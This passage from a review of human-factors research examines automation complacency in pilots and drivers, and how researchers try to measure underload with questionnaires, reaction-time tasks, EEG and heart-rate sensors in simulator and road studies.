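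That other experiment gives more direct evidence that the tasks compete. People did all three tasks by hand, then let the software do one of them for ten minutes at a time. When the software took over the joystick task, they detected gauge faults more accurately, but this benefit faded with practice. Competition may be strongest while people are still learning the manual tasks, so the result may not hold for experienced pilots.

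### Monitoring with nothing else to do

The main evidence that competing tasks cause missed failures is that Parasuraman and colleagues found people detected failures efficiently when they had only the gauges to monitor, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This result also suggests that trust alone does little harm, because people watching constant automation had the same opportunity to become complacent whether or not they had other work.

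The comparison has some weaknesses. The 1993 paper had 40 participants, so if 24 were in the first experiment, only 16 were in the second. Detection may also have been so good that variable reliability could do little to improve it. And removing the manual tasks would also have removed any instruction to concentrate on them, which was itself a reason to ignore the gauges.

Even the more reliable automation in these experiments failed twice every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman used automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple vigilance task.

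People doing all three tasks were more likely to detect the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten, while people who only monitored the engine display detected it equally well in both periods. This fits the competing-tasks account, because the engine display was hard to monitor for long only when people had other tasks. But people doing all three tasks were also worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had to detect all of them themselves. Competing tasks therefore don't fully explain the missed failures. Automation also made monitoring worse, although the greater rarity of failures may have contributed.

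The simple vigilance task is harder for the competing-tasks account to explain, because people doing it had no competing tasks, yet they too were more likely to detect the signal early in the task than late. So monitoring can decline without competing tasks. A supporter could reply that the ordinary vigilance decrement is a separate problem and that a complex display protects people from it, but the account does not explain why it would.

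A study with a single failure also yields very little information from each person, because they either detect it or do not. Suppose 9 of 12 people detect an early failure and 6 of another 12 detect a late one. Detection appears to fall from 75 to 50 per cent, but a difference this large would often arise by chance. For the same reason, similar early and late detection rates in the monitoring-only group do not rule out a modest decline.

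### An air traffic aid that failed twice

A few years earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether air traffic controllers would rely too much on a planned computer aid. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had an aid that pointed out such pairs, but it missed one in the first half-hour and another near the end. Each missed pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

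| | First pair missed by the aid | Last pair missed by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 20 of 20 detected it, in 28.2 seconds on average | 15 of 20 detected it, in 26.0 seconds |
| Students without the aid | 20 of 20 detected the same pair, in 14.1 seconds | 16 of 20 detected it, in 23.9 seconds |

The aid did not make students significantly more likely to miss a pair. They were slower with it at the first failure, mainly because some took very long, but the difference at the end of the session was small and not significant. Thackray and Touchstone had instead predicted that dependence on the aid would grow over the session. Perhaps the first failure taught the students to keep checking.

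These results also fit the competing-tasks account. The students had no drifting target to keep centred and no fuel tanks to manage. They monitored well even though the aid pointed out 22 of the 24 pairs that appeared during the two hours, making it about as reliable as the better automation in the 1992 experiment. But the studies differed in other ways. Thackray and Touchstone told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of their job, and suspected this had motivated them to keep looking. Students with and without the aid rated their effort about equally.

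The difference in how long failures lasted may matter just as much. Someone who checks a display every 30 seconds will catch only a third of failures that last ten seconds, but every failure that lasts 90 seconds. The same habit would look like complacency in Parasuraman's simulation and like good monitoring in the air traffic task. Anyone comparing the two studies therefore cannot be sure that the extra tasks caused the difference in missed failures.

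### More reliable machines and more experienced supervisors

The automation in these studies was much less reliable than most people would accept in an aircraft. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) reported two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

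Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also monitored worse as they gained experience with the system, and when monitoring required more thought. The 1992 experiment had found no effect of reliability, but it compared 56 per cent with 87.5 per cent, and both levels may have been too low to show one.

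Monitoring got worse with practice, which suggests that people had learned to leave the system alone. If busyness were the only problem, monitoring should have improved, because practice should make flying easier and leave more attention for the displays. But everyone in these studies had a manual task, so the studies cannot show whether the same people would have become worse at monitoring without one.

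It is also hard to tell whether trust caused the poor monitoring. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that seems to describe the same studies, reports that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were worse monitors overall. People trust reliable machines more, but with such machines they also have fewer failures to practise on and less reason to expect one. Either could impair monitoring even if trust had no effect.

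Many of the findings may not require a special attitude to automation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built from a network of simple units, that reproduces complacency and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and occasionally returning control to the operator. The model shows that a fairly general mechanism may be enough to produce these results, although a model can fit results without working as people do.

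### Whether infrequent checking is a mistake

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. They argued that the two overlap and depend on similar attentional processes. How people divide their attention depends on the person, the situation and the machine, so complacency is less of a character flaw than the everyday word suggests.

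If complacency is a way of dividing attention, it may sometimes be a sensible one. Moray and Inagaki objected that researchers often infer complacency from missed failures alone. A supervisor with several tasks should check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, and even the best checking schedule will miss some failures. Before calling a supervisor complacent, an experimenter must work out how often the supervisor should have checked.

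A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that each check costs c because it takes attention from other tasks, that failures occur at an average rate of λ per minute, and that every minute a failure goes unnoticed costs L. If the supervisor checks every T minutes, she will notice a failure after T/2 minutes on average. Her total cost per minute is then c/T + λLT/2, which is lowest when:

best T = √(2c ÷ λL)

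Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check she makes and 10 points for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. If the machine fails twice every ten minutes, she should check it once a minute. If it fails once every 500 minutes, she should check it every ten minutes, and a failure will typically last five minutes before she notices it. Checking more often would lose her more points than it saved, though an observer might call her complacent.

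The 1992 experiment partly answers this argument. On average, the variable automation failed more often than the better constant version and less often than the worse one. If people had based their checking on the average failure rate, those with the variable version should have had a detection rate between those of the two constant groups, but they did much better than both. Their manual scores were no worse, so the extra checking seems to have interfered little with their other tasks. This makes it hard to argue that neglecting the gauges was a sensible way for the constant group to save effort. Moray and Inagaki's supporters could still answer that a machine whose reliability keeps changing needs more checks, because the supervisor has to find out how well it is working now.

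*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best checking strategy for a similar flight simulation. This strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the simple formula above. When the modellers applied this standard to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others. That supports the complacency explanation, but these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. They may have performed poorly partly because they took time to learn a good strategy.

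### What eye movements and later trust studies add

Eye tracking can show how often people check a machine, whether or not they catch its failures. If trust makes people neglect automation, those who trust it more should look at it less. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* mentions signs of this pattern in earlier work by the same research team, but describes the evidence on trust and attention as scarce.

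In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed eye movements from a later version of the kind of multitask simulation that Parasuraman used. They measured how predictably people's eyes moved between parts of the screen. People who trusted the automation because of how well it performed moved their eyes more randomly. The researchers found no such link for trust based on how the automation worked or what its designers intended. The finding supports a connection between trust and attention, but it doesn't show that trust leads to neglect, because people's eyes can move more randomly without looking at the gauges less.

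At least one well-known finding about trust is in doubt. In 1996, Muir and Moray published experiments on trust and human intervention in a simulated process plant. Lee and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant and found different patterns. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. The failure does not bear directly on the gauge experiments, but it weakens the case for treating trust as a well-understood cause of how people supervise machines.

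### Whether to make reliability vary

If steady reliability breeds neglect, a designer might be tempted to make a machine less steady. The combined performance of machine and supervisor shows why this is usually a bad bargain. If the machine catches a share r of faults and the person catches a share d of the rest, together they catch:

r + (1 − r) × d

The variable automation caught 72 per cent of faults on average. A person who catches 80 per cent of the faults it misses would raise the total to about 94 per cent. A machine that always catches 99 per cent does better even if its supervisor notices nothing. The supervisor becomes valuable when such a machine fails completely. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could be harmful at that point, even if the automation had previously been 99 to 100 per cent reliable.

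A gentler approach is to vary what the supervisor sees without making the machine worse. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more security alerts automatically when the human operator is overloaded. Its designers recognise that this could teach the operator to approve everything, especially under a heavy load, so they would have the operator review a sample of cases at intervals, partly to keep the automation from seeming constantly reliable. This follows the logic of the 1992 experiment, but the people in that experiment had to find the failures themselves. An operator given a case to review already knows where to look, and may not get better at noticing failures that nobody has pointed out.

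## Can underload be measured apart from boredom, fatigue and low effort?

All five explanations predict that people will sometimes miss failures, so counting missed failures cannot show which explanation is right. They differ on whether, just before the failure, the supervisor is drowsy, short of attentional capacity, thinking about something else, exhausted by watching, or busy with another task. To test them, researchers have to measure her condition while she monitors. Dehais and colleagues object that MART, in particular, is hard to turn into anything measurable.

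A measure of underload must show that demand is low and that the low demand has put the supervisor in a worse state. It must also distinguish this state from boredom, lack of sleep and low effort. No single instrument is known to do all of this.

### Why good performance reveals so little

When a car steers itself, an experimenter has to judge the driver by how she handles failures. If the automation fails once every 500 hours on average, about 90 per cent of drivers will face no failure in 50 hours, and they would have perfect records even if they had slept the whole time.

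The experimenter can stage more failures, but this gives the supervisor more to do and leads her to expect them, which may remove the underload. A supervisor can also mask the underload by making an effort to stay alert, as in de Waard's scheme.

### Asking people about their workload

In the original NASA-TLX, people also judge how much each of its six scales matters to the task, and researchers weight the overall score accordingly. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings.

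One would expect an underloaded supervisor to give low ratings, but so would someone who finds the job easy and does it well. A supervisor who is struggling to stay awake may also rate her effort as high. In this invented example, two people get the same overall score:

| Scale (0 to 100) | Relaxed and attentive | Struggling to stay awake |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 30 | 10 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 5 |
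| Time pressure | 25 | 5 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 15 | 20 |
| Effort | 35 | 70 |
| Frustration | 25 | 40 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

The separate ratings are therefore more informative than their average. But a supervisor who rates effort high and mental demand low may be drowsy because she slept badly rather than because of the job.

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) summarises a 2014 review by de Winter and others of 32 studies, mostly in simulators. Workload ratings were 21 per cent lower on average with automation, but only 13.5 per cent lower with Level 2 systems. Ratings for Level 2 ranged from 23 to 40 out of 100 and ratings for manual driving from 23 to 66, so one cannot infer from a low score that the automation was on.

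Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, argue that the older questionnaire leaves out the tasks that automation creates. Their version is for Level 3 cars, in which the driver may do something else until an alarm signals that she must take over. She rates 19 statements from 1 to 7, on topics including safety concerns and the demands of the car's displays and alarms.

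They tried it on 25 students in a 15-minute simulator session that alternated between automated and manual driving. The answers were consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.86), and overall scores correlated at 0.6 with the NASA-TLX. But the two questionnaires' scales for time pressure and performance showed almost no correlation.

The trial provides little evidence about underload because the students worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet whenever the automation was driving. They also filled in the questionnaires only once, at the end, so their answers mixed automated driving with takeovers and manual driving. Mosaferchi and colleagues equate the average score of 3.17 out of 7 with 45 out of 100, but the lowest possible answer is 1, not 0, so the true equivalent is about 36. By their conversion, a person who chose the lowest answer every time would still score 14, which would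 seriously distort any measurement of very low workload.

Other questionnaires measure the person's state rather than the task. People fill in the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire before and after a task, and researchers look for changes in their engagement, distress and worry. Stapel and colleagues describe a road test by Heikoop and others in which professional drivers supervised a Tesla on a motorway. The drivers rated their workload at only 19 out of 100, and their engagement fell during the drive.

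This combination looks like underload, but boredom would also lower engagement. Passive fatigue is defined as the tiredness and loss of engagement that come from long monitoring with little to do, so a loss of engagement on a questionnaire cannot distinguish it from underload.

### Measuring spare attention with a tone

Young and Stanton's attention ratio depends on where drivers look. The detection-response task, a secondary task, avoids this by using sounds or vibrations. Every few seconds, the driver hears a tone or feels a vibration and presses a button strapped to her finger. Researchers take slow responses as a sign that she has little attention to spare. Stapel and colleagues cite figures suggesting that ordinary driving slows responses by about 52 milliseconds, and that counting backwards from a three-digit number while driving slows them by another 125.

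Underload is hard to identify from response times because it could make a driver respond faster or slower. If she has her full capacity and little to do, she should respond faster than usual, but if she is drowsy or daydreaming, she should respond more slowly. A slow response might therefore mean that she has too much to do or too little.

The tones also give the driver something to do. In the experiment by Stapel and colleagues, drivers rated mental demand at 32 per cent without the tones and 37 per cent with them. Such a small increase would not matter much in heavy traffic, but it could relieve the monotony that an experimenter wants to study.

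### Lower ratings but slower responses

Stapel and colleagues compared these two kinds of measure on Dutch motorways. Eight Tesla owners and eight people who had never used driving automation drove a Tesla Model S on a busy Amsterdam ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway. They drove each road once manually and once with the automation, for about ten minutes each time, and responded to tones during the second five minutes. Because some data were missing, the response times cover only six of the owners, and the workload ratings cover seven.

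| | Response by hand (ms) | Response with automation (ms) | NASA-TLX by hand | NASA-TLX with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | 491 | 548 | 48 | 24 |
| Owners, quiet road | 386 | 379 | 32 | 10 |
| Novices, busy road | 460 | 532 | 43 | 43 |
| Novices, quiet road | 420 | 451 | 30 | 25 |

The owners rated their workload about 23 points lower with the automation on, while the novices' ratings hardly changed. Yet drivers responded to the tones 38 milliseconds more slowly on average when supervising. If slower responses mean higher load, the owners' workload rose slightly even though they rated it lower.

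The slowing averaged 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 milliseconds on the quiet road. The quiet-road figure was too small to distinguish from no change, but the difference between the roads was not itself statistically significant. The owners rated their workload lowest on the quiet road with the automation on, which was also where they gave the fastest responses in the table. So a workload rating of 10 out of 100 does not necessarily mean that a supervisor has become slow to react.

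Stapel and colleagues rejected underload as the cause of the slowing because drivers did not report feeling sleepier with the automation on, their responses did not get slower over time, and the slowing was greater where there was more to watch. They also doubted that MART could explain it. Supervisors would have less spare attention than manual drivers only if their capacity shrank by more than the demand fell, but Young and Stanton expect spare attention to increase.

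Stapel and colleagues concluded that attentive monitoring is demanding and that experienced users underestimate how demanding it is. This is plausible for the busy road, but the owners' minds may have been wandering, which would also fit their low effort ratings, lack of sleepiness and slow responses. They asked the drivers about mental demand, alertness and trust, but not about their thoughts. Thought probes would have helped to separate the two explanations, though daydreaming seems less likely in heavy traffic.

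The evidence that monitoring is harder than driving is also weaker than the evidence that the measures disagree. In an earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Stapel (2017) concluded only that attentive monitoring takes about as much attention as driving by hand. In both papers, the owners felt that automation had reduced their workload, but their responses to the tones showed no reduction.

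The owners came from a Tesla forum, so their ratings may partly reflect how much they like the car. The experimenters also told every driver to stay attentive, and a safety instructor sat beside each one. Ordinary supervisors may watch much less carefully. In *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on. A driver who responds quickly to a tone because she has stopped watching the road is poorly prepared to take over.

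In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, eight people who drove three Level 2 cars on public roads rated their workload higher when they used the automation. Whether automation appears to cause underload may therefore depend on the workload measure, the road and how well the drivers know the system.

### Heart, pupils and brain

Physiological measures can run for a whole shift without giving the supervisor questions to answer or extra tasks to do. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more even. An underloaded supervisor should therefore have a slower, more variable heartbeat, but so should a relaxed or sleepy one. Talking, moving or breathing differently can also change the reading.

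Stapel and colleagues found no effect of automation or traffic on heart rate or its variability. The novices' heart rates fell during the trip by about 0.034 beats per minute each minute, or roughly three beats per minute over an hour and a half, probably because they were getting used to the car. A researcher who had recorded only heart rate might have mistaken this fall for the onset of underload.

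Pupils tend to widen under high mental load, so narrow pupils might indicate low load. But pupils also respond strongly to light, which is hard to control on a road with tunnels and low sun. Volunteers in Gouraud and colleagues' drone study also had narrower pupils when their minds wandered, so a narrow pupil could reflect either low demand or mind wandering.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) reviews early findings that harder tasks increase theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the head and decrease alpha activity (8 to 13 cycles per second) further back. Low demand should therefore lower theta and raise alpha. Fatigue researchers expect both to rise as people tire, so more alpha could mean either low demand or fatigue, and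 theta might help to separate them. But the pattern varies with the task. In one experiment, a harder memory task lowered alpha without changing theta when people were learning the material, and raised theta without changing alpha when they had to recognise it.

The EEG engagement index combines the three bands:

engagement index = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Researchers usually add up the activity from four electrodes at the top and back of the head. With 6 units of beta, 10 of alpha and 8 of theta, the index is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33. A lower value should mean that the person is less engaged, but different changes can produce the same fall, as these invented figures show:

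| | Beta | Alpha | Theta | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Alpha rises as her mind wanders | 6 | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Theta rises because the task gets harder | 6 | 10 | 14 | 0.25 |

The third row may be less likely in practice, because theta increases most at the front of the head, where none of the usual four electrodes are placed. But anyone who sees only the index cannot rule it out.

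Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) chose the index beta / (alpha + theta) by letting several candidate indices control a system that switched between manual and automated modes. If an index tracks engagement, the system should be stable when it hands work back to a person as the index falls, and unstable when it does the reverse. The chosen index came closest to this pattern. The test shows that the index responds when people gain or lose a task, but not that a low value predicts missed failures.

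Later evidence conflicts. *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, a 2020 review, reports that the index falls during long watches and rises with task load. In *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (2024), the index hardly changed with the attention a task required, and it rose in the last condition, which was monotonous and repetitive. The suggested reason was that people were trying to stay attentive. If so, the index is responding to effort, and an underloaded person fighting to stay awake could appear fully engaged. A simpler ratio of beta to alpha did better in the same experiment.

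Near-infrared imaging measures changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain by shining light through the scalp. Dehais and colleagues propose using it, among other methods, to detect when the prefrontal cortex becomes less active, as a general sign that a person's performance is likely to deteriorate. They expect activity to drop when monitoring is unrewarding, but they also cite evidence that it drops when a task becomes so difficult that people give up. The signal might be a useful warning whatever its cause, but it would not help much in choosing between theories of underload, since overload could also produce it.

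### Several sensors on train drivers

Using several measures at once might help if each has a different weakness. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, recorded brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, sweating and blinking in professional train drivers. Fourteen drove in a simulator and six others on a real track. Each drove for 15 minutes both before and after a tiring hour-long memory task, in which they heard a series of numbers and typed in the latest one or one from up to three steps earlier.

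The drivers' average sleepiness rating on a nine-point scale rose afterwards, from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the track. Their heartbeats became more variable and their breathing slowed in both settings, as Bosch and colleagues had predicted. Brain activity, blinking and sweating did not change as predicted.

None of these changes was statistically significant, and none on the real track could have been. With six drivers, the usual two-sided form of the test that Bosch and colleagues used gives a p-value of 0.031 even if every driver changes in the same direction, which is too high after correcting for testing several measures. Bosch and colleagues did not report how accurately the sensors could tell a tired driver from an alert one. They regard heart-rate variability and breathing as the most promising measures, but the results justify only a larger trial.

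The study used an hour of hard memory work to cause fatigue, but a monitoring system would have to detect fatigue from inactivity. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fatigue may affect the body differently. All the drivers did the memory task, so there was no comparison group to show whether they would have relaxed by the second drive without it.

Nobody could have told from the drivers' performance that they were sleepier. They sounded the horn when they saw an orange target beside the track, and on average they did so faster on the second drive, in 3.7 seconds compared with 4.5 in the simulator. Practice is the most likely reason, though they may have tried harder because they felt tired. They also missed about as few prompts as before from the dead man's handle, a control that train drivers must keep operating to show that they are awake. Drivers can learn to operate it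 automatically, without paying much attention to the track.

Practical problems were worse on the real train. Vibration interrupted cable connections, and several wireless sensors running at once overloaded the Bluetooth link. Bosch and colleagues obtained usable blink data from only three of the six drivers.

### No redline for too little work

Human factors researchers use "redline" to mean the workload above which performance breaks down. Nobody has established a similar threshold for underload on any of these instruments.

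Better sensors alone will not solve this. Wang (2025) found that several heart, skin, breathing and eye measures still respond when drivers of conditionally automated cars take on extra mental work. These measures can help detect an increase in load, but they do not show how far a reading can fall before a driver becomes unsafe. If a safety authority set a minimum score of 20 on the NASA-TLX, the owners on the quiet road would have averaged well below it, although they responded quickly. A supervisor struggling to stay awake might score above it because she rated her effort as high.

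The limit would also depend on how much time the job allows for a response. To find the limit for a particular job, researchers would have to vary the workload, take a reading before each staged failure and identify the level below which people miss failures or respond too late. They would then have to test whether the same limit worked for new people on other days, including people who had slept badly.

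Even a fairly accurate sensor could give many false warnings. Suppose a driver is dangerously underloaded for 5 minutes in every 100, and a sensor flags 90 per cent of those minutes and 10 per cent of the others. It will correctly flag 4.5 minutes and wrongly flag 9.5, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false warnings but miss more of the dangerous minutes.

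## Does low demand by itself make people miss automation failures?

The evidence does not yet show that low demand by itself makes people miss automation failures. In several experiments, people supervising a car reacted more slowly than people driving it, but automation does more than lower demand. It also takes away control, gives people a reason to expect the machine to act and, over an hour, seems to make them drowsier. When experimenters have made the monitoring itself easier, people have usually caught more.

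### What a fair test needs

A fair test would lower demand and hold constant everything else that might cause a miss. The automation should be equally reliable in both conditions, because people check a reliable machine less often. Both groups should watch for the same length of time, be equally sleepy, and have the same reasons to expect the machine to handle a problem. The test must also include a failure that people need to notice, because a slow heartbeat doesn't show that someone missed one.

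Comparing supervisors with manual drivers does not meet some of these conditions. A manual driver has no automation to trust and already has her hands on the wheel. A cleaner comparison would be between two groups of supervisors, one of which has less to watch.

Testing with rare failures also requires many participants. Suppose 10 per cent of people miss a single staged failure at moderate demand and 20 per cent miss it at low demand. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, an experimenter needs about 200 people in each group. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) lists 20 papers on vigilance in partially automated driving, and the largest study had 184 participants in total. Only half of the papers included manual driving. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how quickly people respond, staged many hazards, or relied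 on proxies such as blinking.

### Slower reactions to a sudden hazard

Saxby and colleagues' research on passive fatigue produced some of the main evidence that supervising automation slows people down. In an experiment that McWilliams and Ward describe, 168 people in separate groups used a driving simulator for 10 or 30 minutes. A parked van suddenly pulled out in front of them. People who had been supervising the automation responded more slowly and reported a lower workload than people who had been driving by hand.

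Nobody could practise for the van or learn to expect it, which is a strength of the design. But even a fully attentive supervisor needs time to work out that the car will not avoid the van and then take over. Her slower response could reflect low demand, trust in the automation or the time it takes to reach for the controls.

According to *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Saxby and colleagues found that engagement fell mainly after about 30 minutes of automated driving. This looks more like fatigue building up than the immediate loss of capacity that Young and Stanton reported.

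Neubauer and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 184 people drove for 35 minutes. Some drove without automation, while others could switch it on when they wanted. The group with automation responded more slowly to a critical event and their engagement fell further, but both groups rated their workload about the same. McWilliams and Ward interpret the slow responses and low engagement as signs of a vigilance decrement despite the workload ratings. If the ratings are accurate, though, lower workload cannot explain the slower responses.

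The other experiments in the review had mixed results. In one, 36 people responded faster to critical events when the car automated only part of the driving (Level 1) than when it controlled both speed and steering (Level 2). This looks like a dose effect, with more automation doing more harm, but people at Level 1 also still had to control either speed or steering themselves. In another, 24 people responded more slowly as the drive went on, although no drive lasted more than ten minutes, and those with lower heart rates were slower, which fits the arousal account. A third experiment, with 30 people and two critical events per drive, found no significant difference between manual and automated driving. McWilliams and Ward suggest that two events may have been too few to reveal a difference.

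### A smaller brain response after five minutes

If low demand has an effect of its own, the effect should appear before people get tired. Solís-Marcos and two colleagues tested this in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*. Twenty people each completed six simulator drives of about five minutes, three by hand and three with the automation on. The researchers randomised the order but never scheduled three automated drives in a row. They told the drivers that the automation was not fully reliable and that they should always monitor it.

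Drivers heard a tone every second and pressed a button for the one in five that was high-pitched. Electrodes recorded the P3, a brain response that peaks roughly a third of a second after a signal and tends to be larger when a person gives the signal more attention. Drivers rated the automated drives as less demanding, and their P3 was smaller during those drives. This was the opposite of the result in earlier experiments, where an easier main task led to a larger response to a second task, presumably because people had more attention to spare.

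This study controls for fatigue better than most because the drives were short and drivers rated themselves about equally sleepy in every condition. The researchers thought that either the drivers' capacity had shrunk, as Young and Stanton propose, or the drivers had put in less effort.

Another of their results counts against low demand as the cause of the smaller P3. Drivers found 70 km/h less demanding than 120 km/h, but speed did not affect the P3. Slowing down may not have reduced demand enough to shrink it. Otherwise, something about automation other than its lower demand must have made the P3 smaller.

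It is also unclear whether a smaller P3 does any harm. Drivers responded correctly more than 98 per cent of the time in all six conditions, and automation did not slow their responses. The researchers staged no emergency, and a tone every second gave drivers fairly steady work.

### Hazards that the automation cannot detect

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards throughout the drive. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they did detect. They also found the work demanding and stressful. The experiment doesn't show that low demand caused the decline in monitoring, because every participant was supervising.

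The same researchers then varied how demanding the monitoring was. Sixty people supervised a car for 40 minutes as it drove through fog past other cars waiting at junctions. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button when this happened. They knew the automation could not detect these cars, so they had no reason to rely on it for this task. Some drivers passed 15 cars a minute and others passed 30. For half of the drivers, the cars alternated between left and right, while for the rest the side was random.

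Drivers caught more of the dangerous cars at the slower rate, and more when they knew which side to watch. If low demand harmed detection, they should have done worse in these easier conditions. Even so, across all the conditions, drivers caught every dangerous car in only about 14 per cent of the ten-minute periods.

The researchers concluded that overload was probably causing the decline. But 15 judgements a minute, each based on a brief glimpse through fog, is hardly too little to do, and drivers rated their workload above the middle of the scale on average. Both rates could lie on the overloaded side of an inverted U. Depletion theory also predicts a steeper decline when monitoring is harder. Detections fell by 20 per cent over the drive in the hardest condition and by 6 per cent in the easiest, but with only 15 people in each condition, this difference could be due to chance.

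Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) added a manual condition in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* to find out whether supervising is worse than driving. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the road* that detections fell over 40 minutes in both conditions, but only supervisors became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, however, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) describe the manual drivers' performance as unchanged. In both accounts, the supervisors' performance deteriorated more.

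This result is hard to explain with depletion theory, because the manual drivers had to steer as well as watch for hazards, which should have used up their attention faster and made their performance decline sooner. A depletion theorist could reply that experienced drivers steer with little effort, or that steering draws on a different pool of attention. The result is among the best evidence that doing less can make people worse at detecting hazards. However, steering gave the manual drivers control of the car as well as more to do, and either could have kept them attentive.

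It is also unclear what went wrong with the supervisors. Their false alarms stayed level in the first experiment, fell in the second and rose in the third. The researchers thought the fall might be due to training, where dangerous cars had been more common than in the drive itself. If supervisors were simply growing more cautious about reporting danger, their false alarms should have fallen in all three experiments.

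### An hour of driving and an hour of supervising

Scanlon and colleagues came closer to a fair test by having the same people do both jobs. Twenty-eight people spent an hour driving a simulator by hand and an hour supervising it while it steered. Half drove by hand first. The simulator controlled the speed in both conditions. In the manual hour, gusts of wind pushed the car more than a metre sideways every 12 to 15 seconds, and drivers had to steer against them. In the automated hour, the car corrected for the wind. Drivers also pressed a button whenever they saw a parked car sticking out into the lane.

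| Measure | By hand | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (converted to a scale of 0 to 100) | 41 | 35 |
| Correct responses to parked cars | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Sleepiness afterwards (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Engagement afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Automation lowered workload, but drivers supervising it detected hazards as well as manual drivers did. The differences in sleepiness and engagement were small enough to be due to chance. Supervisors responded slightly faster than manual drivers in the first 20 minutes, then slowed to about the manual drivers' speed. No single comparison between supervisors and manual drivers was significant, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if capacity shrank in the first minute.

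Other measures showed a larger difference. Supervisors' eyes were closed two to three times as much as manual drivers' eyes, even in the first ten minutes. Supervisors also had more alpha and theta brain activity, which fits fatigue better than low demand alone, so they were probably more tired as well as less busy. If they had missed more hazards, drowsiness would have been as good an explanation as low demand.

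They did not miss more, but the hazards were easy to see. Each parked car was in view for 3.5 seconds, about ten times as long as in the foggy drive, and roughly a hundred of them stuck out over the hour. A drowsy supervisor could look away briefly and still catch nearly all of them. The experiment shows that people can supervise for an hour without missing obvious, frequent hazards, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a single brief one.

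*Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Körber and colleagues that also found signs of fatigue, in twenty people who supervised a simulated car for about 42 minutes. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, report that the participants' pupils narrowed steadily, their minds wandered more towards the end and their responses to tones tended to slow. The experiment had no manual drive for comparison, so an equally long one might have produced some of the same changes. In Scanlon and colleagues' experiment, manual drivers also strayed further from the centre of the lane over the hour, from an average of 0.53 metres at the start to 0.62 at the end.

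### Attention to billboards, and results from real roads

Drivers supervising automation may miss things on the road because they are looking at something else. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with the automation on. On each drive, they passed ten billboards showing the logos of well-known companies. Afterwards, they took a surprise recognition test with 35 logos, 15 of which had not appeared. People were more likely to look at the billboards on the automated drive, and more likely to recognise those logos later.

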